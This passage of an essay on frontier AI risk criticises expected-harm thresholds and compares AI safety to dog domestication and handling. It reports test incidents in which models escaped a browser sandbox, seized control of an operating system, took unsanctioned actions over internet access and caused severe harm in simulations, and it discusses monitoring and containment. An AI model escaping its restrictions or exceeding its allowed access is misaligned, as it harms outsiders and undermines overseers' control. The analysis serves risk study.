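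OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level after the model broke out of a web browser's protections in tests and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The classification resembles the XL Bully ban, which is based on a dog's build instead of its behaviour. Such a rule makes sense when the possible harm is great and nobody can measure its probability. OpenAI also requires safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model, but the threshold's wording doesn't specify how often those safeguards may fail.

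Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum standards that outsiders could check. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they calculate expected harm as

Expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For example, a million attempted attacks a year, with a 1% chance of success and $10,000 of harm per success, would cause $100 million of harm. If an AI model doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the total would be $400 million, so the model would account for $300 million. The calculation then adjusts for how the company releases the model, because anyone who can download it can also remove its safeguards.

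The inputs to this formula are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage worldwide, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and call their other inputs illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose a figure for biological weapons. For AI that speeds up AI research, they propose a threshold based on how fast the technology is improving.

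The proposal also covers people who use AI to cause harm, while in the AISI and Anthropic incidents nobody had asked the model to attack outsiders. The formula could count tasks instead of attempts and failures instead of successes, but it would then need the deployment failure rate, which nobody has measured. California's and New York's laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and that definition includes no maximum probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of risk criteria and the decision about how much risk to accept among the field's unsolved problems, and Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on the best way to model the risks.

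### Are dogs a reassuring precedent?

In *The canine model of AGI*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen compares AI to dogs. He argues that dogs prospered by making people fond of them. People fed and bred the friendly ones, and put down the nasty ones or kept them away from children. Chatbots face similar pressure, because people recommend and pay for the ones they like. Cowen suggests that people and AI could settle into a relationship that benefits both.

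This argument's weakness is that being likeable and being safe are different qualities. They go together fairly well in dogs because a bite is obvious, so owners know which dogs to stop breeding. A chatbot can please its users while giving them bad advice, and customers cannot select against failures they never see. Selection also works only after failures happen, which is tolerable when each one injures a single person. Cowen could reply that AI developers can replace a model within months, while breeders needed many generations to change the dog. He also claims only that a peaceful outcome is plausible.

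An essay on the website Human Progress argues that AI should be easier to make safe than dogs. Dogs still bite because breeding never completely removed their wolf traits, whereas AI has no wild ancestor that evolved to compete and survive. People decide which systems to build and release, so they can aim for AI that never resists being switched off. Training also gives developers finer control than breeding does, since they can adjust a model's weights after every batch of examples.

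However, the recent incidents show that a system can do serious harm by pursuing an ordinary goal too hard, without a survival instinct. AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete the task they had been given, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents. Some evidence suggests that developers can correct this. In Anthropic's simulation, the rate of severe harm fell from about 80% in Mythos 5 to about 30% in two newer models. But Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and GPT-6 Astra did much worse than its predecessor in AISI's simulation, so newer models are not always safer.

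In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that doctors and soldiers who work with AI systems they cannot fully understand should see themselves as handlers instead of users. A dog handler learns what a particular dog can and cannot do, and remains responsible for what happens when it is sent in. Wood accepts that the comparison is imperfect and treats it as a starting point.

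Handlers make mistakes too, as when detection-dog teams reported drugs in a church that contained none. A handler watches one dog at a time, while the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. AISI noticed its incident through general security monitoring, three days after the first unsanctioned action. Wood's best reply is that a handler who cannot keep up should not let the system work alone. AISI has since decided to monitor its tests as they run and to restrict internet access, which is roughly equivalent to watching a dog and keeping it on a lead.

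The most serious objection to all three arguments is that dogs are safe largely because they are weak. In 1994, American dogs bit about 8.6 people per 100 dogs, but most victims could pull away, and hardly any died. If ten million AI instances failed as often as dogs bite, and every failure killed someone, 860,000 people would die each year instead of 9. The deaths linked to XL Bullies suggest that strength matters, although owners may be responsible for some of them.

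Dogs rarely kill people partly because they are weak, but domestication must also have made them restrained. A large dog could easily kill the toddler it lives with, and almost none do. The failures of a powerful AI system are also unlikely to all be fatal, just as most dog bites are not.

People could also limit an AI system's power by restricting its access, as a fence restricts a dog. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But a system with little access is less useful, and people make mistakes when they set the restrictions. Anthropic told its models in the prompts that they had no internet access, although a configuration error had left it open. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as newer ones became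 more capable.
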